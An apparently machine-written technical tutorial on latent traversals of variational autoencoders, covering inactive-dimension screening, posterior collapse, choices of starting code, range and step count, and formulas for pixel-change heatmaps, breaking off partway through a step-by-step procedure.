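# Latent traversals and pixel-change heatmaps: inspecting what each latent variable of an image generator does

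## Latent variables, decoders and the idea of a traversal

An image generator turns a short list of numbers, its latent variables, into a picture. A latent traversal is a way of finding out what one of these variables does. An investigator changes it in steps, keeps the others fixed and looks at the resulting pictures. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, did this with a generator that had learned from photographs of celebrities. As one of its 32 latent variables went from −3 to 3, the head in the picture turned, whichever photograph supplied the starting point.

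The row of pictures shows only what the generator does with this number. The generator learns this during training rather than having it chosen in advance, and the trained network has no labels describing what each number does.

A row of pictures is easy to misjudge by eye, so some investigators also draw a change heatmap, an image in which the brightness of each pixel shows how much that pixel changed across the row. The idea also works for data other than photographs. *Exploring coupled tropical Pacific variability within a Multi-branch β-Variational Autoencoder* (2026) uses a version of it in which a line relating the decoded value to the latent variable is fitted for every cell on a map of the ocean, and the slopes are then mapped.

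### The variational autoencoder

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), the model behind most early traversals. A VAE consists of two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an image x and outputs a posterior mean μⱼ and a posterior standard deviation σⱼ for each latent dimension j. These describe a bell curve of values that the dimension might take for that image. The decoder takes a latent code z, which has one value per dimension, and outputs an image.

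During training the decoder does not receive the posterior mean itself. It receives a noisy version,

zⱼ = μⱼ + σⱼεⱼ,

where εⱼ is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). A large σⱼ therefore leaves the decoder with only a rough idea of where the image sits on dimension j.

The model also has a prior, the distribution that the codes should follow overall. Kingma and Welling used independent standard normals, one per dimension, and most later work kept that choice. The −3 and 3 in the face example are therefore standard deviations of the prior. 99.7% of each dimension's prior lies between them, although that range may not be right for a given model.

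Training minimises a loss with two parts. For one image it is

loss(x) = reconstruction error(x) + KL(x).

The reconstruction error is large when the decoded image differs from the original. With a Gaussian model of the pixels it amounts to squared error, and with a Bernoulli model, which suits black-and-white images, to cross-entropy. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, taken here between the image's posterior and the prior. For normal distributions it has a closed form:

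KL(x) = ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − ln σⱼ²).

(Minimising this loss is the same as maximising a lower bound on the log probability that the model gives to the data, which is where the two parts come from.)

If μ = 0 and σ = 1, the posterior equals the prior and the dimension's KL term is zero. If μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, the KL term is ½(4 + 0.01 − 1 + 4.61), or about 3.8 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) compares each latent dimension to a noisy channel whose capacity is at most the average KL term. To transmit more information, the encoder has to spread the means of different images apart or shrink the standard deviations, and the loss penalizes both.

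A dimension that has μ near 0 and σ near 1 for every image is inactive. It carries almost no information about the image, so training does not push the decoder's output to depend on it, and a traversal of it gives a row of nearly identical pictures. An active dimension does carry information about the image, which increases the KL term of the training loss.

One more distribution matters for traversals. The aggregate posterior is the average of the posteriors of all N images in the dataset,

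q(z) = (1/N) Σₙ q(z | xₙ),

and it describes where the codes of real images actually lie. The loss pulls each image's posterior towards the prior, so the aggregate posterior follows only indirectly and may not match it. Nor does a good match prove that a dimension is in use. On an active dimension, many narrow posteriors at different places can add up to a standard bell curve. On an inactive one, every single posterior already is that bell curve. The two aggregates look alike, and only the posterior standard deviations of individual images tell the dimensions apart.

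### What a weight on the KL term changes

The β-VAE differs from the VAE by one coefficient:

loss(x) = reconstruction error(x) + β · KL(x).

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2016), in *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning*, derived the weight β from the problem of reconstructing as well as possible while keeping the KL divergence below some limit. β is the multiplier that enforces the limit. The model is the ordinary VAE at β = 1 and has no KL penalty at β = 0. At β = 4, the dimension in the example above adds about 15.2 nats to the loss instead of 3.8, so using it lowers the total loss only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than that.

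The 2016 argument for why this would separate an object's position from its size borrowed from neuroscience. According to an old hypothesis, the visual brain removes redundancy from its input and represents statistically independent causes separately. A tight limit on capacity pushes the model to do the first, and a prior with independent dimensions pushes it to do the second.

Independence between the latent dimensions cannot by itself determine the axes, because a standard normal prior is the same in every direction. If position lies along dimension 1 and size along dimension 2, rotating the pair by 45 degrees makes each dimension a mix of position and size, but the prior fits exactly as well as before.

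Burgess and colleagues proposed an explanation for why different factors end up on different latent dimensions. An error of a few pixels in an object's position harms the reconstruction much more than a slight error in its rotation. The model should therefore use more capacity for position, which means giving it a smaller posterior standard deviation. But the encoder outputs one standard deviation per dimension and no correlations between dimensions, so it can encode two factors with different precision only if they are on different dimensions.

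They tested the first half of this with a simplified generator that received the true factors of small white shapes through a channel of adjustable capacity. Below 5 nats, only position got through. Scale began to appear at around 6 nats, followed by shape and then rotation, and at 23.8 nats the reconstructions were good. This order supports the claim that some factors reduce a pixel-by-pixel loss more than others. It is weaker evidence for the second half, because the generator received factors that were already separated.

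Allen (2024), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, has since made the second half precise. Let J be the decoder Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every pixel with respect to every latent dimension, with one column per dimension. If the decoder is linear, the best posterior covariance Σ satisfies

Σ⁻¹ = I + JᵀJ / (βs²),

where I is the identity matrix and s² is the variance of the pixel noise. Each off-diagonal entry of JᵀJ multiplies two columns of J pixel by pixel and adds up the products. A VAE forces Σ to be diagonal, so those entries have to vanish for the model to reach its optimum, and the pixel changes belonging to any two dimensions must then be orthogonal. That rules out the 45-degree rotation, provided the two factors differ in strength.

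For a real, curved decoder, the relation holds only on average over each posterior and has an extra term. Allen suggests this looseness is one reason VAEs separate factors in some runs and fail in others. A higher β widens the posteriors, so the constraint applies across more of the latent space. In Allen's experiments on the same kind of white shapes, averaged over five runs, disentanglement broadly rose with β when the posterior covariance was diagonal but showed no clear trend when it was full. This is fairly direct evidence that the diagonal posterior produces the disentanglement and that β affects how strongly it does so.

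In the 2017 experiments, a higher β often gave blurrier reconstructions, and the model could lose factors that change few pixels. When β was too high, the latent variables became entangled again, because the channel had too little capacity to represent each factor separately.

### Disentangled and interpretable

A factor of variation is a property that differs between the images in a dataset, such as position, size or lighting. The factors in a synthetic dataset are known because the program that draws the images sets them, but for photographs people have to judge what the factors are.

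A representation is disentangled if each latent dimension corresponds to one factor and is unaffected by the others. A traversal grid, with one row per dimension, gives a first impression of whether this is true. *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (2025) includes such a grid for Shapes3D, a dataset of computer-drawn objects. In one row, only the viewing angle changes, while the wall's colour and the object's colour, size and shape stay the same. In another row, several attributes change together, so that dimension is not disentangled.

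Statistical independence is a weaker property. As Higgins and colleagues pointed out in 2017, principal component analysis also projects data onto independent directions, but those directions do not generally align with the factors.

A latent dimension is interpretable if a person can understand its effect and predict it. *Disentangled Representations in Neural Models* (2016) defines the term similarly, and its definition requires prediction in both directions, from the data to the representation and back. A disentangled dimension of an image generator is often interpretable too, because people are good at seeing the causes behind images, but a dimension can have either property without the other.

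A representation can be disentangled without being interpretable. The same work gives the hypothetical example of a model of stock prices, whose most disentangled representation might contain a single latent variable that blends news sentiment, consumer confidence and the expected moves of the central bank. That variable could be one real factor in the market and still mean nothing to a reader. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) adds a case that could arise with images. Suppose a dimension depends on brightness alone, but in shuffled order, so that −1 is dark, −0.9 is bright and −0.8 is middling. Nobody could guess how the next step would change the image.

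A latent variable can be interpretable without being disentangled. In the 2017 celebrity model, for example, traversing one latent variable changed the image from an elderly man to a younger woman. A viewer can describe that row of images and predict how it continues, but the variable changes two factors, age and sex, together.

People often disagree about what a latent dimension does. Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, asked 300 people to label 11 dimensions of a β-VAE for faces, choosing from 17 options. On average, 32.1% chose the same label for a dimension, compared with 11.8% expected by chance. Agreement ranged from 70.5% on the clearest dimension down to 10.9%, no better than chance. The model was trained on only 2,100 faces, and a larger dataset might well have given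 clearer dimensions. This disagreement would not have shown if a single investigator had chosen the names.

### Early traversals and the Gaussian blob

Kingma and Welling had already published something close to a traversal. They trained VAEs with two latent dimensions on handwritten digits and on pictures of one man's face, then decoded a grid of points covering the latent plane. A printed grid cannot cover a space of ten or thirty dimensions, so the practical substitute is to vary one dimension at a time.

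In 2016, Higgins and colleagues made traversal grids for a model with ten latent dimensions and β = 4. They trained it on 737,280 small images of a heart, an oval or a square, covering every combination of 32 horizontal positions, 32 vertical positions, 6 sizes and 40 rotations. They then encoded one image and varied each dimension in turn from three standard deviations below the prior mean to three above, keeping the other nine at the values inferred from that image. Two dimensions changed the shape's horizontal and vertical position, one changed its size and two rotated it. The other five were inactive.

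Rotation took two dimensions, a small departure from one dimension per factor. They varied roughly like the sine and cosine of the angle. A full turn ends where it began, so a single number cannot represent the angle without a jump.

The 2017 paper applied the same grids to celebrity faces, rendered faces and chairs, with a traversal range of −3 to 3, and compared the β-VAE with the plain VAE. On celebrity faces, the plain VAE's dimension for turning the head also changed the expression, the apparent sex and whether the person wore glasses.

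Faces have no agreed list of factors, so viewers have to judge such comparisons by eye. In 2018 Burgess and colleagues published a simpler case that leaves little to judgment. Each image showed one blurred spot, a Gaussian blob, on a black background. Only the blob's horizontal and vertical position varied, so a perfect representation needs two latent dimensions. They trained a plain VAE and a β-VAE with β = 150, encoded a seed image, and traversed each dimension from −3 to 3.

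The plain VAE spread the two factors over four dimensions. The blob moved smoothly along much of each traversal, but at certain points a small step in the latent variable moved it to a distant or inconsistent position. Near those points the decoded image was often poor or contained two blobs. The β-VAE used two dimensions, and small steps always produced small movements.

Their explanation is based on how much the posteriors of different images overlap. Under a weak KL penalty, the posteriors can be narrow and barely overlap, so placing very different images next to each other in latent space adds little to the reconstruction error. A heavy penalty makes the posteriors wide, and the decoder then often receives a code that could have come from a neighbouring image. These mix-ups add the least error when neighbouring images look alike, so training favours a latent space in which images change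 without jumps.

Moving the blob sideways changes largely the same pixels as moving it up, those around its edge. But the two patterns of change are orthogonal, because when they are multiplied pixel by pixel, the positive and negative products cancel. Two well-separated dimensions can therefore have change heatmaps that overlap almost completely.

This is now a historical result on toy data with a known answer. It illustrates the two outcomes but doesn't indicate how often a β-VAE will separate the factors in photographs. Allen notes that, in general, nobody can recover factors from data under a Gaussian prior without further assumptions or information.

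The method has changed little. In *Variational views for self-supervised learning in radio astronomy*, Joseph Alphonse and colleagues (2026) trained a β-VAE with eight latent dimensions on images of radio galaxies and varied each dimension from −3 to 3 while holding the others at zero. Some dimensions changed a galaxy's orientation or the separation of its lobes, the clouds of radio emission on either side of the core. Others produced irregular, diffuse changes that were hard to name.

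### The procedure in five lines

1. Choose a starting code, the latent vector at which the other dimensions stay: the prior mean, for example, or the code of one real image.
2. Choose a range for the dimension under study, often −3 to 3, and a number of steps.
3. Decode the code at every step.
4. Compute how much each pixel changed over the steps, and draw the result as a change heatmap.
5. Interpret the decoded images and the heatmap together, and treat any name for the dimension as a hypothesis to check.

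## Choosing the starting code, the range and the dimensions to vary

The first two lines of that procedure are ambiguous. An investigator who "holds the others at their mean" could be using any of three means. "Three standard deviations" is also unclear, because the standard deviation of the same latent dimension can be 1 in one sense and 0.014 in another. A more basic question, to be settled before these two, is which dimensions to traverse.

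### Screening for inactive dimensions

A trained VAE often has many inactive dimensions, which can be identified from the encoder's outputs before decoding any images. The usual method is to average dimension j's term in the KL formula, ½(μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − ln σⱼ²), over about a thousand images.

Suppose one dimension encodes the horizontal position of a shape and, for some image, has μ = 1 and a posterior variance of 0.0002. Its KL is ½(1 + 0.0002 − 1 + 8.52), or about 4.26 nats. An inactive dimension with μ = 0.05 and σ = 0.95 has a KL of ½(0.0025 + 0.9025 − 1 + 0.1026), or about 0.004 nats. The first value is about a thousand times larger, so the exact threshold hardly matters.

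The gap can be just as wide in a real model. In *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026) passed 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST through the encoder of a VAE variant with 15 latent dimensions. Seven dimensions had posterior variances below 0.1 and an average KL of about 8 nats, while the other eight averaged about 0.003 nats. These figures come from one training run, but the other runs looked similar.

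Some researchers check the posterior means and standard deviations separately. *Data-driven discovery of thermal illusions through latent-space geometry* (2025), which applies a VAE with five latent dimensions to temperature fields, counts a dimension as meaningful if its posterior means vary a lot across the training set and its posterior standard deviation is low on average. A common shortcut is to use only the means. In *Neighbor Embedding Variational Autoencoder* (2021), Tu, Liu and colleagues call a dimension active if the variance of its posterior means exceeds 0.01.

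That threshold is very low. If the codes have mean 0 and variance 1 over the whole dataset, then μ² + σ² averages 1, and the average KL reduces to the average of −½ ln σ². A variance of 0.01 among the means therefore leaves a posterior variance of about 0.99, or only 0.005 nats. Nakagawa, Kato and Suzuki (2020) note in *Quantitative Understanding of VAE as a Non-linearly Scaled Isometric Embedding* that the posterior variance generally falls below 0.1 once a dimension carries more than 1.2 nats. A dimension that carries between 0.005 and 1.2 nats counts as active, but its traversal may show very little.

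This affects how to interpret a count of active dimensions. One β-VAE in Tu and colleagues' experiments, with β = 0.9, had 27 active dimensions out of 32. But its total KL was only 5.48 nats, or about 0.2 nats per active dimension, which corresponds to a posterior variance of roughly two thirds. The encoder therefore gave only a vague indication of where an image sat on most of them. Listing the KL values is more informative than reporting the count.

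Screening can also make a traversal grid look better than the model is. *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling* (2025) shows galaxy-image traversals for only the six most sensitive of ten dimensions to save space, and puts the rest in a supplement. Omitting dimensions is fine as long as the reader knows what is missing. CEA's plotting module, *Source code for pynet.models.vae.utils* (2020), sorts the rows by KL and prints each row's value beside it, which makes the cut-off easy to see.

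### Posterior collapse

Posterior collapse is the usual name for a dimension becoming inactive. It can affect some or all dimensions. If all of them collapse, no information about the image reaches the decoder, and a traversal reveals nothing.

A powerful decoder makes collapse more likely. Tu and colleagues trained VAEs on Omniglot, a dataset of handwritten characters, with a decoder that generates an image one pixel at a time, basing each pixel on the ones before it. Such a decoder can produce plausible characters with little help from the latent code, so the model can avoid most of the KL penalty by ignoring the code. Their plain VAE had two active dimensions out of 32. When they gave the KL term a small weight at first and raised it to 1 over ten epochs, six dimensions were active.

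Adding latent dimensions did not consistently increase the number of active ones. With that same schedule, models with 8, 16 and 64 dimensions had 5, 7 and 4 active ones. The type of model matters more. Lang and colleagues trained six kinds of VAE on MNIST, and the largest number of active dimensions in any run of each kind ranged from 7 for their own variant to 14 for a β-VAE. The number of active dimensions is therefore not a count of the factors of variation in the data.

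Partial collapse is not necessarily a fault. If seven dimensions are enough to reconstruct the images well, the other eight are unnecessary.

Collapse can be hard to recognise in a traversal because the pictures sometimes vary even though the dimension has no effect. Tu and colleagues' decoder draws pixels at random, and when they traversed a collapsed dimension, the pictures looked like unrelated samples. Someone who expected identical pictures could easily conclude that the dimension changes everything.

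They confirmed the diagnosis by moving in random directions, changing all 32 dimensions at once. The characters changed in a visible, orderly way. Repeating this with the two active dimensions set to zero made the order disappear.

If a generator adds randomness of its own, the investigator should use the same random numbers at every step of a traversal. *Efficient Flow Matching using Latent Variables* (2025) does this for a generator that turns random noise into an image, guided by a latent code. The starting noise stays the same along each traversal, so any difference between the pictures comes from the code.

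### Three places to hold the other dimensions

The simplest starting code is the prior mean, with zero in every dimension. It requires no image or encoder and is the same for every model with a standard normal prior, so it suits a quick first look or a comparison between models. Nakagawa and colleagues used it for celebrity faces, and it is the default in Lightning Bolts, a library of machine-learning components.

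A weakness of starting from zero is that zero is not a typical code. The prior density is highest there, but when the code has many dimensions, almost none of the probability lies nearby. The squared distance of a standard normal sample from the origin is the sum of its squared coordinates, each of which averages 1, so in 32 dimensions a typical sample lies about √32, or 5.7, from the origin. Only about one sample in 50,000 lies within a distance of 3. A traversal from zero shows what the latent variable does to an image that is average in every respect at once, and the dataset may contain no such image.

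How much this matters depends on the number of active dimensions, because the decoder ignores the others. With two active dimensions out of 32, the distance measured over those two is only about 1.4, and the zero code is unremarkable. Nakagawa and colleagues' face model had 26 active dimensions, so the distance was about 5.1.

A second choice of starting code is the average code of the dataset. *Rate-Distortion Optimization Guided Autoencoder for Isometric Embedding in Euclidean Latent Space* (Kato, Zhou et al., 2020) averages each dimension over all the encoded images and holds the other dimensions at those averages while varying one. This suits its model, which learns the distribution of its codes during training and has no fixed prior centred on zero. In a well-fitted VAE the average code is close to zero, so it has the same weakness as starting from zero. If the average is noticeably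 different from zero, the aggregate posterior does not match the prior, and the average is the better starting code.

But an average can also fall in a gap between the codes of real images. In Higgins and colleagues' 2016 model, for example, two dimensions encoded the sine and cosine of rotation, so the codes lay around a ring. Their average is the ring's centre, which corresponds to no angle. A traversal that starts there and varies one of the two dimensions crosses the ring from one angle to the opposite one.

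*A Controllable Appearance Representation for Flexible Transfer and Editing* (2025) reports a similar case for the appearance of materials. Its model spread hue over two of its six latent dimensions, which correspond to perpendicular directions on the colour circle. Varying each dimension in its own row shows only two slices through the circle, while a grid that varies both together, as in that paper, shows all of it.

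The third choice is the posterior mean of one real image. The decoder has been trained on codes very close to this one, so the traversal should start from a recognisable reconstruction. However, the result may not apply to other images. For example, a dimension that changes the frame of a pair of glasses might seem to do nothing if the starting face has no glasses.

The remedy is to start from several images. *A Controllable Appearance Representation* includes traversals from three samples that the model had not seen in training, alongside a traversal that does not start from an image. Lang and colleagues average over 1,000 images. They hold the other dimensions at a random draw from the image's posterior instead of at its mean. For strongly active dimensions, the draw and the mean are almost the same, and for inactive ones, the difference does not affect the decoder's output. Each row should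 use a single draw, because a new draw at each step would add changes unrelated to the dimension under study.

*Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder* (Kleinman, Achille and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes prior traversals from posterior traversals. A posterior traversal starts from the code of an encoded image and varies each component. These names are useful, but they don't specify the range. In CEA's module, choosing a posterior traversal changes both the starting code and the range, and the range makes a bigger difference.

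### Three standard deviations

The prior's standard deviation is 1 by definition. The standard deviation of the dataset's codes along one dimension has to be measured, and so does the standard deviation of the encoder's posterior for one image. The second of these itself has two versions, because one can measure the spread of the posterior means or the spread of codes sampled from the posteriors. The sampled codes vary for both reasons at once:

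variance of sampled codes = average of σⱼ² + variance of μⱼ.

The values below are for the two example dimensions above. They are based on the assumptions that the position dimension fits the prior and that the inactive dimension's posterior means have a standard deviation of 0.05.

| Standard deviation | Position dimension (active) | Inactive dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1 | 1 |
| Posterior means across the dataset | 1.00 | 0.05 |
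| Sampled codes across the dataset | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Posterior for one image | 0.014 | 0.95 |

The sampled codes have nearly the same spread in both columns. Kato and colleagues found the same with a β-VAE of 256 latent dimensions trained on celebrity faces. They traversed each dimension over two standard deviations of the dataset's codes on either side of the average. The variance was about 1 in every dimension, but some traversals changed the picture noticeably and others hardly at all. So the spread of the codes gives a sensible range but doesn't indicate which dimensions matter. In their own model, which has no fixed prior, the variance was concentrated in a few dimensions and did indicate which ones matter.

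Setting the range by the posterior standard deviation gives a much narrower traversal. With a posterior variance of 0.0002, the standard deviation is about 0.014, so two standard deviations are about 0.03, while the prior range runs from −3 to 3. If the shape has 32 possible positions, spread evenly between −2 and 2, neighbouring positions lie 0.13 apart. A traversal of two posterior standard deviations either way would not reach the next position, and the investigator might conclude that an important dimension does nothing.

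On the inactive dimension, three posterior standard deviations either way give a range of −2.85 to 2.85, almost the same as the prior range. The posterior range narrows as the encoder becomes more precise, so it is widest on dimensions that have no visible effect on the image.

Nakagawa and colleagues worked out what a posterior-sized step does to the image. If the reconstruction error is the sum of squared pixel differences, then in a well-trained model

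(size of the image change per unit of zⱼ) × σⱼ = √(β/2)

in every active dimension. One posterior standard deviation therefore changes the picture by about the same small amount whichever active dimension is moved. They checked this on celebrity faces, with a perceptual measure of similarity in place of squared error. The squared change averaged 1.83 times the predicted value, but it was nearly the same across the 26 active dimensions, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The size was off, while the evenness held up well.

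A posterior range therefore shows only how small a change the encoder can still register. It doesn't help to compare dimensions, because it makes them all look about equally important. Over a fixed range, by contrast, the change grows as σⱼ shrinks. When Nakagawa and colleagues moved single dimensions from −2 to 2, those with the smallest posterior variances changed the background brightness, the direction of the face and the hair colour. Dimensions in the middle of the ranking made minor changes, such as to facial expression, and an inactive one changed almost nothing.

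Using a larger multiple of the posterior standard deviation helps only if the posterior is fairly wide. *Efficient Flow Matching using Latent Variables* varies ten coordinates of a 20-dimensional code for an image of the digit 3 by up to five posterior standard deviations in each direction. Many of the resulting images show a 3 in a different style, and varying some coordinates produces other digits. For the position dimension above, five posterior standard deviations would be 0.07, which is too small to reach the next position.

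### Ranges taken from the data

A range of −3 to 3 suits a dimension whose codes follow the prior, but whether they do has to be checked. Vemishetty and Arora (2025), in *Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models*, trained several VAEs on simple white shapes and found that the codes in some dimensions had a standard deviation well below 1. If the standard deviation were 0.2, a traversal to 3 would end fifteen standard deviations from zero.

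They replaced the fixed range with one that runs from 1.5 times the smallest value to 1.5 times the largest in a batch of 128 images. This range adapts to narrow dimensions, but the factor of 1.5 extends the traversal well past every code in the batch. For a dimension that follows the prior, the largest of 128 values is about 2.6 on average, so the range would extend to about 3.9, further than the fixed range. The minimum and maximum also depend on the most unusual images in the batch and tend to move further out as the batch gets larger.

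Percentiles are steadier. BehaveNet's *make_latent_traversal_movie*, a function that animates traversals for models of animal behaviour, has default bounds at the 5th and 95th percentiles.

Codes can also spread more widely than the prior, and the figures from Lang and colleagues' digit model suggest that this may happen. If an active dimension has a posterior variance of 0.01 and an average KL of 8 nats, its squared posterior means must average about 12.4, which puts a typical code about 3.5 from zero. A traversal from −3 to 3 would then miss many of the real images. The same KL could also come from an extremely narrow posterior, with a standard deviation of about 0.0003 if the means have the spread of the prior.

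Lang and colleagues found fixed ranges less effective at identifying informative dimensions. They preferred ranges centred on each image's posterior mean, with a half-width that was either a multiple of the image's posterior standard deviation or the same for all images. However, if an image has a posterior mean of 2 and the half-width is 3, the traversal reaches 5, where there may be no codes.

Printing the actual endpoints is also useful, because software does not always do what its description suggests. For a posterior traversal, CEA's module calculates the lower end of the central 95% of the image's posterior and uses that value and its negative as the endpoints. This centres the range on zero instead of on the image's posterior mean. With a posterior mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.014, the range runs from −0.97 to 0.97 and leaves out the image's own value. With a mean of 0 and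 the same standard deviation, it runs only from −0.03 to 0.03.

### Leaving the region the decoder was trained on

The decoder extrapolates when it receives a code outside the range of its training codes, so a strange picture there may reflect only the lack of training data. A standard normal value falls outside −5 to 5 only about once in 1.7 million draws. The celebrity dataset that Kato and colleagues used has 202,599 images. In a dimension that follows the prior, the codes of about 550 of them would fall outside −3 to 3, and most likely none would fall outside −5 to 5.

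Even so, wide ranges are common. Lightning Bolts uses −5 to 5 by default, and Tu and colleagues used −10 to 10. This was reasonable for telling dead dimensions from live ones, because a dimension that produces no orderly change even over that distance is probably inactive. It would be a poor way to name features, since the decoder had no training examples for most of that range.

Even if each dimension stays within its own range, the combination of values can be one that never occurs. In the rotation example, the sine and cosine dimensions are each near zero for some images, but never both in the same image. An investigator can check for this by comparing the codes along the traversal with the nearest codes of real images.

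*Quasi Monte Carlo methods enable extremely low-dimensional deep generative models* (2026) uses models with a two-dimensional latent space confined to a square, so a traversal can cover the full range of both dimensions. It also lays a lattice of points over the space, connects neighbouring points and gives a large weight to connections that lead from dense regions of the aggregate posterior into sparse ones. The path with the lowest total weight between two codes then stays near real data where possible.

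Such a path usually changes several dimensions at once, so it no longer isolates the effect of one. To study a single latent variable, it is more useful to keep the straight path and use the density to flag the steps where few real images lie nearby.

### How many steps

Published traversals range from a few steps to 1,000. A program titled *beta vae* uses 5 by default, CEA's module uses 8, and Lightning Bolts uses 11. Tu and colleagues used 100. Lang and colleagues, who calculate the variance of each pixel over the traversal, used 1,000.

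A few steps are enough for a printed row but can hide how the image changes between them. With 8 steps between −1.96 and 1.96, neighbouring codes are 0.56 apart, which is about 40 posterior standard deviations on the position dimension above. In a row this coarse, a reader could not tell the sudden jumps of Burgess and colleagues' plain VAE from ordinary movement.

Coarse steps also distort a heatmap. If a small shape moves further between steps than its own width, the heatmap shows separate spots instead of a continuous band. An even number of steps has the minor disadvantage that the printed row leaves out the midpoint of the range.

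More steps add little computing time when the decoder is small. Lang and colleagues' settings for MNIST, with 1,000 images, 1,000 steps and 15 dimensions, require decoding 15 million pictures, and each evaluation took them about 14 minutes on graphics processors. But a thousand steps are rarely necessary. A simple test is to double the number of steps and see whether the heatmap changes.

### A recommended default

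For a VAE with a working encoder, a good default is to start from the codes of about ten real images and vary each active dimension over the range that the dataset's codes cover.

The first step is to encode at least a thousand images and sort the dimensions by average KL. If there is a clear gap, as in the MNIST example, the next step is to traverse every dimension above it and list the rest as inactive. If there is no gap, it is better to traverse them all, because any cut-off would be arbitrary.

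Picking the ten images at random prevents anyone from choosing those that give the neatest rows. Holding the other dimensions at each image's posterior mean gives codes that the decoder can handle, and the rows will visibly differ if the effect depends on the image. Adding one traversal from the zero code allows comparison with other work.

A sensible range for each dimension runs from the 1st to the 99th percentile of its posterior means. This is about −2.3 to 2.3 if the codes follow the prior, and it adapts if they do not. A single odd image has little influence on it. The size of the change in the picture then reflects how much the dimension varies among real images, which makes dimensions comparable. A second traversal can run from −3 to 3, with the steps beyond the observed codes marked as extrapolation.

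A reasonable choice is to use 41 steps for the calculation and print seven or nine of them. With seven active dimensions and ten images, this means decoding 2,870 pictures, which is few enough to repeat the whole procedure whenever one of these choices looks doubtful.

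## Computing a heatmap of the pixels that change

A traversal with 41 steps produces 41 pictures, and a heatmap condenses them into one. Several formulas can compute the heatmap, and they can highlight different pixels for the same traversal.

### Four formulas

Let xₚ(l) be the brightness of pixel p at step l of a traversal with L steps, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The simplest map uses only the two end pictures:

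Eₚ = |xₚ(L) − xₚ(1)|.

This end-to-end difference takes a single subtraction and discards everything between the ends.

The mean absolute difference compares every step with the picture decoded from the starting code, in which the pixel has brightness xₚ⁰:

Mₚ = (1/L) Σₗ |xₚ(l) − xₚ⁰|.

The variance compares every step with the pixel's own average over the row, x̄ₚ:

Vₚ = Σₗ (xₚ(l) − x̄ₚ)² / (L − 1).

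The decoder Jacobian column doesn't need a full traversal. It contains the derivative of every pixel with respect to dimension j at a single code, and two decoded pictures are enough to estimate it:

Jₚⱼ ≈ (gₚ(z + εeⱼ) − gₚ(z)) / ε.

Here gₚ(z) is the brightness the decoder outputs at pixel p for the code z. Adding εeⱼ raises dimension j by a small amount ε and leaves the other dimensions unchanged. The column has one entry per pixel, so it can be displayed as an image.

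### A bright spot on five pixels

Suppose a picture is a row of five pixels, and changing one latent dimension moves a bright spot from pixel 2 through pixel 3 to pixel 4. With one step per position, the three pictures are (0, 1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1, 0).

| Map | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end difference | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
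| Mean absolute difference from the left-hand picture | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Mean absolute difference from the middle picture | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Jacobian column at the middle picture | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The end-to-end difference misses pixel 3, which is dark in both end pictures, and any other change that reverses before the end of the row. For example, if a dimension rotated a square by 90 degrees, the end pictures would be identical and the map would be black.

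The mean absolute difference includes all three pixels, but their relative brightness in the heatmap depends on the starting image. This is reasonable for measuring how far a traversal departs from one particular image, but it makes maps from different starting codes harder to compare.

The variance gives the three pixels the same value and needs no starting picture. Its main weakness is that it doesn't depend on the order of the steps. A pixel with the values 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and one with the values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 both have a variance of 0.3, although the first switches once and the second switches five times.

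A pixel's variance also depends on how long a change lasts. If a pixel is white for a fraction f of a long traversal and black otherwise, its variance is about f(1 − f). A pixel that switches once, halfway through, has a variance of 0.25. If a one-pixel white spot travels across 30 pixels, each of them is white for a thirtieth of the time and has a variance of only 0.03, so a small object that moves a long way leaves a faint trail in the heatmap.

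The Jacobian column at the middle picture, estimated here from the pictures on either side, also misses pixel 3. Smaller steps would not help, because a smooth spot is brightest at its centre, where the derivative is zero. For a moving object, the column shows the edges, with one side getting brighter and the other darker.

One more formula deals with order. Liang, Chen and Lai (2026), in *Geometric Decoupling*, studied what happens to the output of a latent diffusion model, a type of image generator that starts from noise, as the noise changes smoothly. They compared the total length of the output's path with the straight distance between its ends. A path much longer than that distance is irregular. They measured this on the model's final latent code, but the same sum works for a pixel:

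Pₚ = Σₗ |xₚ(l + 1) − xₚ(l)|.

In the five-pixel example, Pₚ is 1, 2 and 1 at pixels 2, 3 and 4. Subtracting the end-to-end difference leaves 0, 2 and 0, which reveals the change at pixel 3 that the end-to-end map missed. For the two pixels with equal variance above, Pₚ is 1 and 5. Liang and colleagues also recorded the largest single step on each path. Computing this step for each pixel is a good way to find sudden jumps.

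The variance is the best of these choices for a single general-purpose map. It uses every step without giving any one picture extra weight, and the printed row already shows the order of the changes.

### The feature-variance method step by step

Lang and colleagues based their procedure, Feature Variance Heterogeneity via Latent Traversal (FVH-LT), on this variance. It works for images and for tables of numbers, where columns take the place of pixels. The steps for images are as follows.

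1. Train the VAE R times.
2. In each run, encode n images and record the KL term of every dimension for every image.
3. For one image and one dimension, space L values evenly over the chosen range. Hold the other dimensions at a random draw from the image's posterior.
4. Decode the L codes and compute the variance of each pixel over the L pictures.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every image and every dimension, then average the variances over the images. This gives one map per dimension in each run.
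6. Match the dimensions of different runs and average the matched maps.

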